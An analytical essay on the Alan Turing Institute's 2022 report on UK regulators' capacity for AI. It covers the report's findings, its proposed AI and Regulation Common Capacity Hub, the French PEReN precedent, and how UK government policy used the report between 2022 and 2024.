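# The Alan Turing Institute's 2022 report on common regulatory capacity for AI

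## Why the study was commissioned and how it was done

The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (July 2022) examines how ready the UK's regulators were for artificial intelligence. The Office for AI, the government unit responsible for delivering the national AI strategy, commissioned it. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022), a team of six, studied how regulators oversee the AI that regulated organisations use, such as a bank's credit-scoring model, which they call "Regulation of AI". They also studied "AI for Regulation", or regulators' use of AI in their own work, for instance to choose which firms to inspect. In addition, they asked whether regulators saw a need for "common capacity", meaning ways to coordinate, share knowledge and pool resources on AI. They found gaps in regulators' readiness in both areas and proposed a shared hub to help fill them.

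Regulators' readiness matters a lot in the UK because the country has no single AI regulator. Each existing regulator handles AI in its own field. If the aviation regulator cannot judge an AI system in a cockpit, no general AI authority has the power to do it instead. A technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, was still defending this arrangement in Parliament in November 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*.

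### The UK's regulators

In the UK, a regulator is a body that exercises regulatory powers under legislation. Under the broad definition in the UK government's *List of UK regulators* (2026), these may be powers to set standards, to inspect and enforce, or to license and certify. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, put the number of regulators at around 90, excluding local authorities, and their combined expenditure at £4.9 billion in 2018–19 in its *Regulation overview 2019* (2020).

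Most UK regulators oversee a particular sector. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medicines and medical devices, the Civil Aviation Authority covers aviation, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers the conduct of financial firms. Others enforce one area of law across all sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in hospitals and supermarkets alike, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law. A single AI system can therefore come under several regulators. A lender's credit-scoring model falls under the FCA because lending is a financial service, under the ICO because the model uses personal data, and under the equality commission if it rejects one group of applicants more often than another without good reason.

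The regulators also differ greatly in size. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the Turing report for its clients, gave the Bank of England, the CMA and the Civil Aviation Authority as examples of large, well-resourced regulators. Others are smaller and have one narrow job, such as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. Smaller still is the Farriers Registration Council, which keeps the register of people who shoe horses. Recruiting a team of data scientists might suit the Bank of England but would make no sense for the farriers' council, even though it may one day need to know something about AI.

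### The policy of 2021

The policy of leaving AI to existing regulators goes back at least to 2018, when the UK government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Ministers made the case for it again in the *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021. Their first reason was that the boundaries of AI are unclear, since most of the harms, such as discrimination or unsafe products, are not new, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing. Second, uses of AI vary so much that somebody has to work out the detail case by case, whatever the general law. Third, regulators had already begun to respond, and could act sooner than government could agree a regime for the whole economy. Finally, AI is developing alongside other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, and a rule about one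 risky use can deal with all of them together.

The government was fairly open about the drawbacks. Different sectors might impose confusing or contradictory requirements on the same product. Regulators' remits overlap, so firms do not know which regulator they answer to, and no regulator is responsible for some problems. Regulators might try to fit AI into existing cross-sector frameworks, especially data protection, and neglect risks that do not involve personal data. International standards bodies might also make decisions before the UK had a consistent position.

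Ministers had not yet decided how to regulate AI. They listed three main options for a white paper that was due in early 2022 but came out in 2023: removing existing rules that hold back innovation without good cause, keeping the sector-based approach, or adding some cross-sector principles or rules to it. They wrote that regulators would have to be equipped for the challenges of AI under every option, perhaps with extra capabilities and better coordination. Research into capacity was therefore safe to commission before the main decision, because it would be useful whichever option they chose.

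The European Union had taken the opposite approach in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed an AI Act, a single set of rules for AI across sectors. In passages that Gilbert + Tobin quote, the Turing team said that the British approach would require more and more sector regulators to find out where AI was in use within their remits and anticipate what might go wrong. The team expected this "unprecedented demand for technical know-how" to be hardest for regulators with little experience of fast-moving technology. A single law would also have needed people with technical knowledge to enforce it, but the British approach spread that demand across dozens of organisations that had never had to think about machine learning.

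The UK government was already considering how regulators could coordinate. Its *Digital Regulation*, better known as the Plan for Digital Regulation and published on 6 July 2021, set out three principles for regulating digital technology of all kinds: promote innovation, aim for forward-looking and coherent outcomes, and take account of the international side. The principle about coherence bears most on regulators' capacity. Ministers thought that the once separate regimes for content, competition and data protection were becoming entangled. The government promised to make sure that regulators had the capabilities to keep up, and to look for ways they could share resources and expertise. It was also considering new legal duties on digital regulators to consult one another, and easier exchange of information between them so that firms would not have to answer the same request twice.

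The main body for this was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the CMA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had set up as a voluntary group. The FCA had joined by July 2021, bringing the membership to four. The forum's 2021/22 programme included building skills and work on algorithms, advertising technology and encryption. It also included joint approaches where two regulators' rules overlap, as with the ICO's code on children's data and Ofcom's oversight of video-sharing platforms. This work was useful, but the forum included only four of around 90 regulators, all of them large, and those for medicines, aviation and equality were not members.

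In the strategy's section on "Regulators' coordination and capacity", the government acknowledged that some regulators were ahead of others in understanding what AI meant for their sector, and said "we need all regulators to be able to do this". It gave fairness as an example of overlap, since fairness involves discrimination under the Equality Act, an organisation's use of personal data, and sector rules such as the FCA's guidance on treating customers fairly.

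In the same section, the government said it had begun work with the Turing and with regulators "to examine regulators' existing AI capacities", in particular how they monitor and assess products that use AI and how they cope with AI systems that cross sectors. In a footnote, it added that the work also covered regulators' use of AI to carry out their own legal duties. Both halves of the 2022 report were therefore planned by September 2021, and the link between them, which the report emphasises, came partly from the commission.

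People outside government had the same worry. During 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, convened a panel of experts to help inform the white paper. The resulting report, *Regulate to innovate*, was published that December. *Regulate to innovate* pointed out that the UK had not yet committed itself to an approach, while other governments were drafting laws. It argued that regulators had to treat the general properties of AI consistently while also attending to the peculiarities of each use and business model, two aims that are in tension. A regulator can attend to those peculiarities alone, but consistency requires some common understanding between regulators. The institute wanted the white paper to commit the government to better regulatory capacity and coordination, with more funding for regulators and a central function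 to support them.

### Who did the work

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is an independent charity with its registered office at the British Library in London. Its public policy programme, which advises public bodies on using and governing AI, carried out the study. Helen Margetts, one of the six authors, has directed the programme, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

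The programme had worked with the regulators before. Thomas and Krook list some of this work in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI regulation?* In 2020 the Turing and the ICO published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a guide for organisations that have to explain decisions made by their AI systems. In 2021 the Turing published a report on AI in financial services, which the FCA had commissioned.

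The other party was the Regulators and AI Working Group, which the ICO convenes. The fullest account of its role before the study is in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2021). The Lords had recommended that the ICO develop an AI training course for the staff of all regulators, with input from the Turing among others, and roll it out by July 2021. The government did not commit to a course and referred the question to the working group, which then comprised 32 regulators and other organisations. The group was to form a sub-group, chaired by the ICO and including the Turing, the Office for AI and several key regulators, to "identify gaps, consider training needs and make recommendations".

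Through the working group, the regulators being studied gave the researchers feedback at every stage of the project. This must have helped the researchers to get candid interviews and ask sensible questions, but it also means that the study was not an outside audit. The Turing had also advised several of these regulators. The report concluded that the new hub should be based at an independent centre of excellence in AI, a description that fits the Turing itself. That is a reason to examine the case for the hub's location more closely, though it does not affect the evidence that regulators share the same gaps.

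### How the researchers went about it

According to Gilbert + Tobin, the original idea was to build a survey that could track the AI readiness of every regulator in the country. Readiness meant how far individual staff, whole organisations and the regulatory system around them could absorb AI and the policy changes it prompts. The researchers soon found that nobody had a complete list of UK regulators to send a survey to.

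The accountancy body ICAEW also knows of no comprehensive list of regulators and explains why one is hard to draw up. The government has a general code of practice for regulators and a separate duty on them to consider economic growth. It publishes a list of the bodies subject to each, but doesn't show how far the two lists overlap. Even the official list of March 2026 is by its own description non-exhaustive, has no legal status and includes an email address for corrections. It covers professional associations such as the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which holds powers delegated by another regulator. It also covers bodies that are being phased out, such as the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, which is due to become part of a new Fair Work Agency. Anyone counting regulators has to decide whether to include such bodies.

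There was no list of all regulators, so the Turing team compiled one. Without it, the team could not have calculated what share of regulators replied to the survey, or noticed if a whole group, such as small health regulators, was missing. The lack of a list also suggests that coordination was poor in 2021, since the government wanted all regulators to understand AI but could not have contacted them all.

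The researchers then held in-depth interviews with staff at small, medium and large regulators in different sectors, and piloted the survey. The interviews are the main evidence for the report's conclusions. A pilot is a trial run with a limited number of respondents, mainly to test whether the questions work.

Interviews suit part of what the Office for AI wanted to know, because whether regulators see a need for common capacity is a question about their opinions. Interviews can also reveal obstacles that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. If staff at a very large regulator and a very small one both describe the same difficulty, such as recruiting people who understand AI, it is probably not peculiar to one organisation.

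The interviews cannot measure how well regulators perform, because no interviewee had to assess a real AI system while a researcher watched, and no outside test checked what interviewees said about their own organisations. The report therefore gives no basis for ranking regulators, or for saying what proportion of them could have spotted a biased lending model in 2022. Demand for a shared hub also doesn't show that one would work.

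The study was probably biased in both directions, and it is hard to say which bias was larger. The people most willing to talk about AI readiness tend to work on AI already, and a regulator with no such person is harder to interview, so the study may have made regulators look more prepared than they were. But officials who know that the government has paid for a study of their needs also have a strong incentive to bring up funding.

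Gilbert + Tobin call the range of regulators "representative". That is fair if it means that the interviews covered organisations of different sizes, but it should not suggest a random sample. For comparison, the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that advises the government on regulating new technology, surveyed regulators about innovation for *Closing the gap*. It received 18 responses, about a fifth of the auditors' total of around 90 regulators, from bodies as different as the Civil Aviation Authority and the farriers' council. The council warned against drawing conclusions about regulators in general from the survey alone, and planned to read the results alongside a workshop and case studies. The same caution applies to the Turing's interviews, particularly for conclusions about the smallest regulators.

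## What the report found and the shared hub it proposed

### Two tasks for regulators

To regulate AI, a regulator has to understand how organisations within its remit use it and judge whether existing rules are adequate for those uses. The Alan Turing Institute presented this as a condition for innovation as well as safety. Firms are slower to adopt AI if they cannot tell what a regulator expects of them, or if the public does not trust the technology.

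An inspector can visit a restaurant kitchen or read a sample of a broker's files, but a large online platform's algorithms handle far more data than any inspector could read, and they act much faster. Gilbert + Tobin, drawing on the report, describe this as a challenge even for the CMA and overwhelming for most small and medium regulators. Florian Ostmann, one of the report's six authors, gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee another example (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The CMA's work on fake customer reviews, like much UK regulation, concerns outcomes for consumers, not how firms build or use their technology. Ostmann thought that AI could strain this approach, because regulators may also need to know how a system works and how its developers made it.

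Some regulators had already begun using AI for Regulation. The CMA's data unit had built machine-learning tools to find possible breaches of consumer law on digital platforms. Other UK regulators used risk scores to help them oversee care homes, driving instructors and restaurants. The team also collected ideas and examples from abroad. The Danish competition authority had developed a tool to detect bid-rigging, in which companies secretly agree who will win a public contract. A food safety authority could screen social media for signs that diners at a restaurant had fallen ill. Most UK regulators were interested in such tools but did not yet have much ability to build or run them.

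The team held that any strategy for building capacity had to cover both the regulation of AI and regulators' own use of it, partly because the two require much the same things, such as staff who understand machine learning and a vocabulary they share with colleagues. Someone who has built a model to score restaurants will also have some idea of what to ask a bank about its model. The team also argued that, to be credible, a regulator should use AI in ways consistent with what it tells others to do, especially on questions of good practice that the law leaves open. For example, a care regulator that tells providers to check their software for bias would be less credible if it never checked its own risk scores.

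The practical argument has limits, because running a tool that sorts documents teaches a regulator little about AI in a cockpit, and a regulator with very few staff may have to choose which task to learn first. In finance, though, using AI and regulating it have become more closely linked as firms' systems have grown more autonomous. According to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has called on regulators to adopt agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, and warned that they may otherwise be too slow to monitor the firms that use it.

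### Readiness at three levels

The Alan Turing Institute set out the three levels of readiness again in its 2023 evidence to a Lords inquiry into large language models. Individual readiness consists of the attitudes, perceptions and skills that enable people to take up AI. Organisational readiness depends on a regulator's culture, resources, procedures and ways of learning collectively. System readiness depends on structures outside any one regulator, such as education and arrangements for organisations to cooperate.

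Regulators of every size reported significant gaps at all three levels. At the individual level, staff lacked knowledge of AI, and regulators found it hard to attract and keep people who had it. The team thought technical courses alone would not be enough and wanted staff throughout each organisation to learn about the social and ethical side of AI as well, since a person can understand how a model works without seeing whom it might harm.

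At the system level, regulators had no common language for AI. One interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways". The team also found that regulators too often treated risks as one-offs and so overlooked those that run through the whole system. For example, if banks, landlords and employers all bought the same faulty identity-checking software, each sector's regulator might see a few odd complaints but miss the pattern across sectors.

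Interviewees raised organisational gaps most often. The researchers said regulators lacked "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in new knowledge and use it. A regulator with absorptive capacity starts with a good base of knowledge and skills, can work new knowledge about AI into its existing practices, and has established ways of spreading that knowledge among its staff. Without it, hiring an expert achieves little. For example, a regulator might recruit a data scientist who writes a good paper on how to inspect AI systems. If nobody rewrites the inspectors' handbook, inspections carry on as before, and the regulator loses the knowledge when the data scientist leaves for a better salary. The DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* found something similar among businesses, where larger firms were better at telling users about AI because they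 had turned the rules into templates and routines.

Interviewees largely blamed the organisational gaps on a lack of strong senior leadership. That is plausible, because leaders control most of what absorptive capacity depends on, including specialist posts, time for staff training and revisions to the handbook. The team concluded that leaders needed training in the technology and its social effects so that they could engage with the subject and prepare their organisations for change. Some caution is reasonable, because people who work on AI and cannot get a budget for it will tend to blame senior leaders. A chief executive with a fixed budget and a backlog of inspections might explain the gaps differently.

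The team summed up the difficulties as four obstacles: limited knowledge and skills, insufficient coordination between regulators, trouble leading and managing changes in organisations and attitudes, and a shortage of resources. Because regulators shared these obstacles, the team argued for tackling them jointly. Joint action suits some obstacles better than others. One training course for thirty regulators should cost less than thirty separate courses, and no regulator can coordinate alone. But no outside body can make a board take AI seriously, so a shared hub was least able to close the gap that interviewees raised most often. The team partly accepted this, since it also asked regulators to commit their own resources to working with the hub and to make their organisations more adaptable.

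### From the findings to a hub

Interviewees wanted shared help but rejected two ways of providing it. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they unanimously rejected a single AI regulator for the whole economy. Ostmann later defended the same position before the Lords committee, arguing that risks depend heavily on context. A language model that writes poetry poses different risks from one that recommends medical treatment, and a medical regulator is better placed to handle the medical risks. The argument is good, but the interviewees' unanimity supports it less than it might seem to, because existing regulators would have lost work and influence to a new one.

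They also opposed a coordinating or resource unit inside government because it might threaten their independence. A regulator sometimes has to act against a minister's wishes or investigate a government department, and would not want to rely on technical advice from a team that answers to ministers.

Regulators already had forums for working together, such as the DRCF and the working group that advised the study. Interviewees valued these forums but thought they met only some of the needs, covered only part of the regulatory landscape and lacked secure funding. The interviewees wanted collaboration to produce practical results, not just discussion.

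The team used these views to derive conditions for any new body. It had to build on existing structures and avoid duplicating them. Participation had to be voluntary, but with strong incentives. Its resources had to be useful to regulators of every size and sector. It had to be politically independent and run by a neutral, well-established and respected organisation with expertise in both the technical and non-technical sides of AI.

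The team's answer was the AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, or ARCCH. For independence and expertise, it would have its home at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, which could draw on researchers from many disciplines in the UK and abroad. Interviewees thought of academic institutions as a "safe space" for open discussion. A regulator could admit there that it did not understand a system, without a minister or a regulated firm in the room. The hub would consolidate existing initiatives so as not to crowd the field further. A small regulator could use its training, staff and tools without having to build its own, while a large one could contribute what it had already learned. The hub would have eight functions:

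- bring regulators together on important AI issues and give them incentives to collaborate
- keep up-to-date knowledge of how regulated organisations use AI
- map risks, look for gaps in regulation and watch for problems that are still some way off
- develop ideas for new regulatory solutions
- build prototypes and shared AI tools for regulators
- provide training
- build up people and technical resources that regulators can share
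- give regulators a place to deal with industry, civil society and others

Some of these functions cost much more than others. A small secretariat can convene meetings and write up what it learns, but building tools and lending out specialists requires engineers, computing power and years of funding.

### The French precedent

The report cited PEReN, the *Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique*, as an example of an existing shared body. The French government created it by decree in August 2020 to give public bodies technical help in regulating digital platforms. France's culture ministry said PEReN had about twenty experts, including data scientists with doctorates or engineering degrees. Under an agreement with the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, PEReN's staff can also serve as outside rapporteurs on the authority's cases.

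PEReN handled 70 projects in 2022, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2022*, which its director described as roughly threefold growth since 2021. For one project, on checking users' ages online, PEReN worked with the French data protection authority and Olivier Blazy, a professor at the École Polytechnique, on a prototype that kept a user's identity separate from the sites they visited, so that no single party had both. PEReN also gave the audiovisual regulator technical support on age checks. One team's expertise therefore served two regulators, as the Turing researchers hoped a hub would allow.

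Unlike ARCCH, PEReN belongs to the state. It answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, an arrangement similar to one that British interviewees had rejected. French regulators seem not to have minded. The French parliament allowed a list of independent authorities to use PEReN from late 2021, and during 2022 every one of them confirmed that it wanted to. Independent regulators can evidently accept a centre inside government, at least when it offers skills and leaves decisions to them. PEReN also covers a narrower subject than ARCCH would have, and parliament gave it legal powers to run experiments and research.

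PEReN was only in its second full year when the Turing team cited it, so it was too new to show that such a centre would last. Its funding was also insecure, because in 2022 it had no budget line of its own and the economy ministry's directorate for business paid its staff and running costs. PEReN was still operating in 2025, when it worked with Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, to find out what determines the energy that AI models use to answer prompts (Arcep, 2026).

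### An illustration: a lending tool

A hypothetical case shows how ARCCH might have worked. A lender uses an AI tool to decide who gets a personal loan, based on income, spending records and postcode. A charity's survey suggests that the tool approves about 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another. The gap may have a lawful explanation, such as a difference in income, or the tool may be using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

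The FCA understands lending and can question the firm, but it does not enforce equality law against the lender. The ICO can ask whether the lender uses personal data fairly, but credit risk is not its field, so it may struggle to judge whether postcodes help predict repayment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission knows what counts as indirect discrimination but may have nobody who can test the model. It is also outside the DRCF, where the FCA and the ICO already meet. If each regulator acts alone, the lender may have to answer three different sets of questions about fairness.

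ARCCH could bring the three regulators together early and help them agree on what to test. A data scientist from its shared pool could then run the tool with and without postcodes. If removing postcodes shrinks the gap in approvals a lot and barely worsens the predictions of repayment, the lender will find it hard to justify using them. If the gap stays the same, the regulators will have to look for another cause. The lender may not hold data on ethnicity, in which case the ICO could advise on how to obtain or estimate it lawfully. ARCCH could later turn the test into a tool for other regulators, perhaps to check insurance prices. It could not make the lender hand over the model. The regulators would have to use their own powers for that, and each would still have to reach its own decision under its own law.

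### Objections to the design

The hub's lack of powers would have caused problems when regulators did not cooperate. A voluntary hub cannot settle a dispute between two regulators, and the regulators that most need help may be the least likely to join, since a regulator has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before asking for help. A hub also cannot give its members powers that the law does not. Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee that some regulators cannot make their own rules, some can gather little information, and some have to go through the courts to enforce anything. A witness later told the UK Parliament that recruitment and benefits administration were among the areas with no regulator for AI.

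The team's main reply was that regulators would trust and use a voluntary body that respected their independence. The hub would also have mapped gaps, so it could at least have shown ministers where new powers were needed. But by 2023 the Alan Turing Institute itself seems to have thought that coordination needed more authority. Commenting on the government's proposed central function, it asked for a body "sufficiently empowered to resolve conflicts and uncertainties between regulators".

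Funding was another weakness of the proposed hub. Interviewees had criticised existing forums for lacking secure resources, yet the team proposed that government resource and support the hub's establishment. The Turing's experience after the report shows that even an independent host can be exposed to a minister's priorities. The institute is a charity outside government, but it is supported by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. EPSRC's review (2024) praised the research but attached conditions to the funding. Peter Kyle, science secretary until September 2025, then directed the institute to focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). A hub for regulators of fertility clinics and consumer credit would have fitted poorly into that plan. A funding agreement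 of several years, with the regulators themselves paying a share, might have protected the hub better.

Gilbert + Tobin found the report's account of the problem compelling but its recommendations "modestly incremental", and preferred a plan from the Australian National University that also involved government agencies and the federal cabinet. They argued that AI raises social and political questions that regulators have no mandate to answer. That is true, but the Office for AI had asked about regulators' capacity, and a voluntary hub could probably have started work without an act of Parliament. The more serious problem is how small a hub is relative to what regulators need. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that existing regulators need far more funding, expertise and powers, and that "some shared regulatory capacity" may be needed as well.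 On that view, a hub is a useful supplement but would not make up for weak regulators.

The team defended ARCCH as the only approach that fitted all the considerations interviewees had raised. Those considerations came from the regulators' own preferences, so meeting them all shows that regulators would probably have accepted the hub, but not that it would have protected borrowers or patients better than a body with powers.

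The ideal host resembles the Turing, which suggests that the institute was describing a job it could do itself. The interviews may also have favoured such a host, since an official is unlikely to tell Turing researchers that a research institute would make a poor one. The institute's suitability was also open to doubt. Sanchez-Graells, in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, counted it among the think tanks "closely linked to the development of the policy", which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a neutral host. The review panel of the institute's funder later called its governance a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*.

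None of this refutes the two reasons for choosing a research body, its expertise and the freedom to speak openly there. Few other British organisations in 2022 could have offered both along with existing ties to the regulators. But a university or a consortium might have qualified, and the government could have found out by inviting bids to run the hub.

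## How government policy used the report, 2022 to 2024

### The policy paper of July 2022

Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, dates the Turing report to 15 July 2022. Three days later ministers published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2022), the first full outline of their plans. The outline does not cite the report, and ministers may have finished writing it before the report came out. But officials at the Office for AI had probably seen the findings, because the office had commissioned the study and was also collecting responses to the outline.

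Ministers proposed six principles for AI in every sector. AI should be safe, secure, suitably transparent and fair. An identifiable person or company should be responsible for it, and people should have a way to contest its results. Each regulator would decide what these principles meant in its own field. The principles would have no legal force at first, and ministers asked regulators to consider guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter.

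Ministers wrote only briefly about capacity. They acknowledged that some regulators had invested quickly in AI skills while others lacked the skills they needed. They mentioned "pooled capabilities" and secondments from industry and universities as possible remedies. They also pointed to differences in regulators' powers, which sharing experts would not change. For example, the ICO can fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one for breaking equality law.

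More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. They strongly supported leaving AI to existing regulators but often wanted more central coordination than the small amount ministers had proposed. Some suggested that the DRCF handle coordination, but others doubted it had the capacity. Another suggestion was a new "Centre for AI Governance", which would map risks across sectors, look for gaps in regulation, watch for future problems and supply training. ARCCH would have done all of these. The government's summary does not identify who made the suggestion, so it is unclear whether they had read the Turing report.

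### What the white paper took from the report

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over AI policy in 2023, published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March that year. The white paper reduced the six principles to five by merging safety with security, and again left existing regulators to apply them within their remits.

The government decided against new legal duties for the time being. It expected to introduce a duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles. The government accepted that it might have to intervene further, but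 said it would drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

The white paper cites the Turing report once, in a footnote to a statement that the government's research had "highlighted different levels of capability among regulators" in understanding AI and dealing with its unusual features. The footnote begins "Including but not limited to", so the report is only one of the sources for that statement. The government used the report as evidence of a problem, but the white paper does not discuss the report's solution or mention ARCCH by name.

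The government may have drawn on more of the report than it cited. The government's list of gaps included a regulator's ability to take in knowledge about AI and share it throughout the organisation, which is close to what the Turing team called absorptive capacity. The government also considered setting up a "common pool of expertise", a phrase the Alan Turing Institute had used to summarise its findings. In its consultation, it asked whether a pooled team of AI experts would be the most effective way to fill the gaps.

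None of this proves that officials borrowed from the report. Ministers had already mentioned pooling in July 2022, and the government had since done its own analysis of a few regulators whose work AI was likely to affect most. The government found that some were already world leaders in regulating AI and that others were asking for more support. This matches what the Turing found in its interviews, which makes the finding more credible.

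The government thought the shortage of technical expertise was mainly a recruitment problem, because regulators were competing for a limited supply of suitable candidates. Many of the Turing's interviewees had blamed weak senior leadership for the gaps inside their organisations, but the white paper's list does not include leadership. A pooled team should help a lot if recruitment is the main obstacle, since one specialist can serve several regulators, but it would do much less for a regulator whose leaders never ask for the specialist's help.

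### The central function compared with ARCCH

The government also proposed a set of central functions, which it later combined into a single "central function". It planned to run them itself mainly because someone had to check across the whole system whether regulators were applying the principles consistently, and because risks could otherwise fall between regulators' remits. It praised the DRCF but noted that the forum had not been set up to do all of this work.

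| | ARCCH, as proposed | Central function |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An independent centre of excellence in AI | Government, with a team in DSIT |
| Independence | Politically independent | Part of a ministerial department, with a possible move to an independent body later |
| Main tasks | Convening regulators, mapping risks, training, shared staff and tools | Monitoring risks and the framework, guiding and coordinating regulators, helping innovators |
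| Users | Mainly regulators of every size, on a voluntary basis | Ministers, regulators, businesses and the public |
| Funding | Government support, which does not appear to have come | Government |

The biggest difference was that the government put the central function in a department, where interviewees had not wanted it. It promised that the new arrangements would not undermine regulators' independence. It also recognised that "there may be value in a more independent delivery" in the longer term and planned to review the question at least a year after the white paper, but it gave regulators no date for a move.

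The central function's location could discourage regulators from being open with it. One of its jobs was to monitor how well the framework was working, including how regulators applied the principles, and to advise ministers on changes. A regulator that did not understand a system might hesitate to admit this to the team assessing its performance. On the other hand, a team close to ministers is better placed to get the law changed. If it found that no regulator was responsible for AI in recruitment, for instance, it could recommend wider powers or a new remit directly to ministers, who could propose them to Parliament. A research institute would have to rely on ministers reading its published findings.

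The two bodies' tasks overlapped most on risk. The government wanted a register of AI risks across the economy, which regulators could use in their own assessments, and a team to watch for new ones. It said the risk team would include skilled computer scientists and help smaller regulators without technical expertise understand the risks. ARCCH would have gone further by training regulators' staff, lending them specialists and building tools for them. The white paper's education plans were for businesses and the public. The central functions also left out regulators' own use of AI, although the Turing team had argued that any capacity strategy should cover it.

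The government's example of a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, illustrates the gap. The company wants to set premiums with an algorithm but cannot work out which rules apply, because data protection, equality, consumer and financial law may all be relevant. Under the white paper's plan, the ICO, the FCA and the equality commission would produce joint guidance and might also provide template risk assessments. This would help a company that wanted to comply. But if the regulators suspected that the algorithm was overcharging some ethnic groups, they would need somebody to test it, as in the lending example. The white paper offered a shared pool of experts only as an option for consultation.

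ARCCH does not appear to have received any government funding. Ministers did not commit money to it in the white paper, or when they announced funding for regulators the following year. The proposal seems to have lapsed without a public decision to reject it.

### Money and requests in February 2024

The government replied to the consultation in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has the same title as the white paper. According to the reply, the consultation received 409 written responses. Nearly all of those who answered the question on central functions thought it would help to deliver them centrally. But over a quarter thought research institutes and think tanks could help deliver them, and about a third named regulators, so not everyone who supported central functions wanted to leave the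 work to civil servants.

DSIT had begun to recruit for the function. Its new team to monitor risks across sectors included people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. The department also planned to set up a steering committee of representatives from government and regulators by the spring. Its AI staff had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of the year, but that total included the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, so it is a poor guide to the size of the team that supported regulators. In the same reorganisation, the government dropped the name "Office for AI".

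The main new support for regulators was £10 million to "jumpstart" their AI capabilities. They could use it for research and practical tools to address AI's risks and opportunities, within their own remits or together. This was closer to ARCCH's purpose than anything in the white paper, since several regulators could in principle build a tool jointly. When the government announced the money, it had not decided what to fund, and said it would work with regulators over the following months to find the most promising uses.

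The sum was small, about 0.2% of what regulators had spent in 2018–19. An equal split among the 14 bodies that the government was then asking for plans would have given each about £700,000. Among the roughly 90 regulators counted by the auditors, each share would have been about £110,000, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year. A shared tool could have made the money go further, but the sum could not have paid for a lasting team of specialists at every regulator that needed one.

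The government offered two other kinds of help with skills. It was exploring whether regulators could have more flexibility over pay, which would directly address the recruitment problem. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, promised to improve links between regulators and the AI research it supports, including the Turing's. Regulators might therefore get some of the academic expertise that ARCCH would have offered, but without a shared body to organise it.

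Along with the reply, DSIT published initial guidance to regulators on how to interpret and apply the five principles. In the white paper, the government had promised both within six months, by the end of September 2023, but they came more than four months late.

The government had also written to 13 regulators to ask each to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. They were the four members of the DRCF, the Bank of England, the equality commission, and the regulators for medicines, energy, nuclear safety, workplace safety, legal services, schools and qualifications. The government made the same request to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. It encouraged other regulators to publish their approaches if AI was relevant to their work, but did not write to them individually. The Civil Aviation Authority was not among the 13,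 although it was already preparing an AI strategy.

Each update was supposed to describe the AI risks in the regulator's field, what the regulator was doing about them and its plans for the next 12 months. The government also asked regulators to compare their current capability with what they thought they needed, and to explain how they would get the right structures and skills. The Turing had asked regulators much the same question in private interviews. Publishing the answers would let outsiders compare them and check progress a year later. But regulators were still assessing themselves, and the government let them choose the form and content of their updates, which made comparison harder. They also had more reason to play down their weaknesses in a published update than in an anonymous interview.

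The government's request for updates did not go to many of the smaller regulators, about which the Turing also had the least evidence. Updates from 14 organisations could not show whether the whole regulatory system was ready, though it was reasonable for the government to start with the bodies whose work AI affected most.

### The dispute over whether this was enough

Most critics accepted that existing regulators should apply the rules. They disagreed with the government mainly about whether regulators had enough money and staff, and whether the principles needed legal force.

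Early reactions to the white paper were mixed. Sanchez-Graells noted that the Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society criticised its lack of regulatory ambition to different degrees, while the Turing was more positive. In its evidence during 2023, however, the Turing called for new funding, a pooled team of experts and a statutory footing for the principles. The first two requests followed from its 2022 findings, but the third went further, since ARCCH would have been voluntary. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supported the government's approach but also wanted regulators to have more resources.

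The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) judged the government's approach by whether it covered the whole economy, whether regulators had the capability to carry it out, and whether the government was acting urgently enough. The institute found "significant gaps" in the UK's scattered network of laws and regulators, and made 18 recommendations. It thought people needed clearer rights, and that new institutions were needed to extend protection to every sector. Where no regulator is responsible for a use of AI, the people affected would still have nobody to complain to even if existing regulators had more experts.

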